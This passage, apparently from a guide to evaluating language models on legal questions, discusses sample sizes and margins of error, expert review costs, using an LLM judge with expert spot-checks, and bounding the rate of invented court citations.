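The last column is larger than the margin because a test would miss a true difference the size of the margin about half the time. The standard deviation of 0.3 is an assumption, and a 20-question pilot would give a rough estimate of the real figure. The same formula works for precision. Choosing a model for each question type takes many more questions, because 100 questions split equally among five types leave only 20 per type, with a margin of about ±0.13 for each.

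Expert time is the main cost of testing. Yu and colleagues give rates of an hour to prepare each question and 45 minutes to check each answer. At those rates, testing two models on 100 legal questions could take 250 hours. An LLM judge can reduce this time by comparing every answer with the required points, while experts check a sample of its verdicts. Experts could also check precision on 30 randomly chosen questions. This would take about 45 hours for both models, but would widen the margin of error to about ±0.11 if the standard deviation is again 0.3.

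Even a 100-question test can't rule out rare but serious errors. If a model invents no court decisions in 100 answers, it could still invent them in up to 3% of its answers overall, at 95% confidence. A firm that can't accept that rate needs someone to check every citation, whichever model it chooses.
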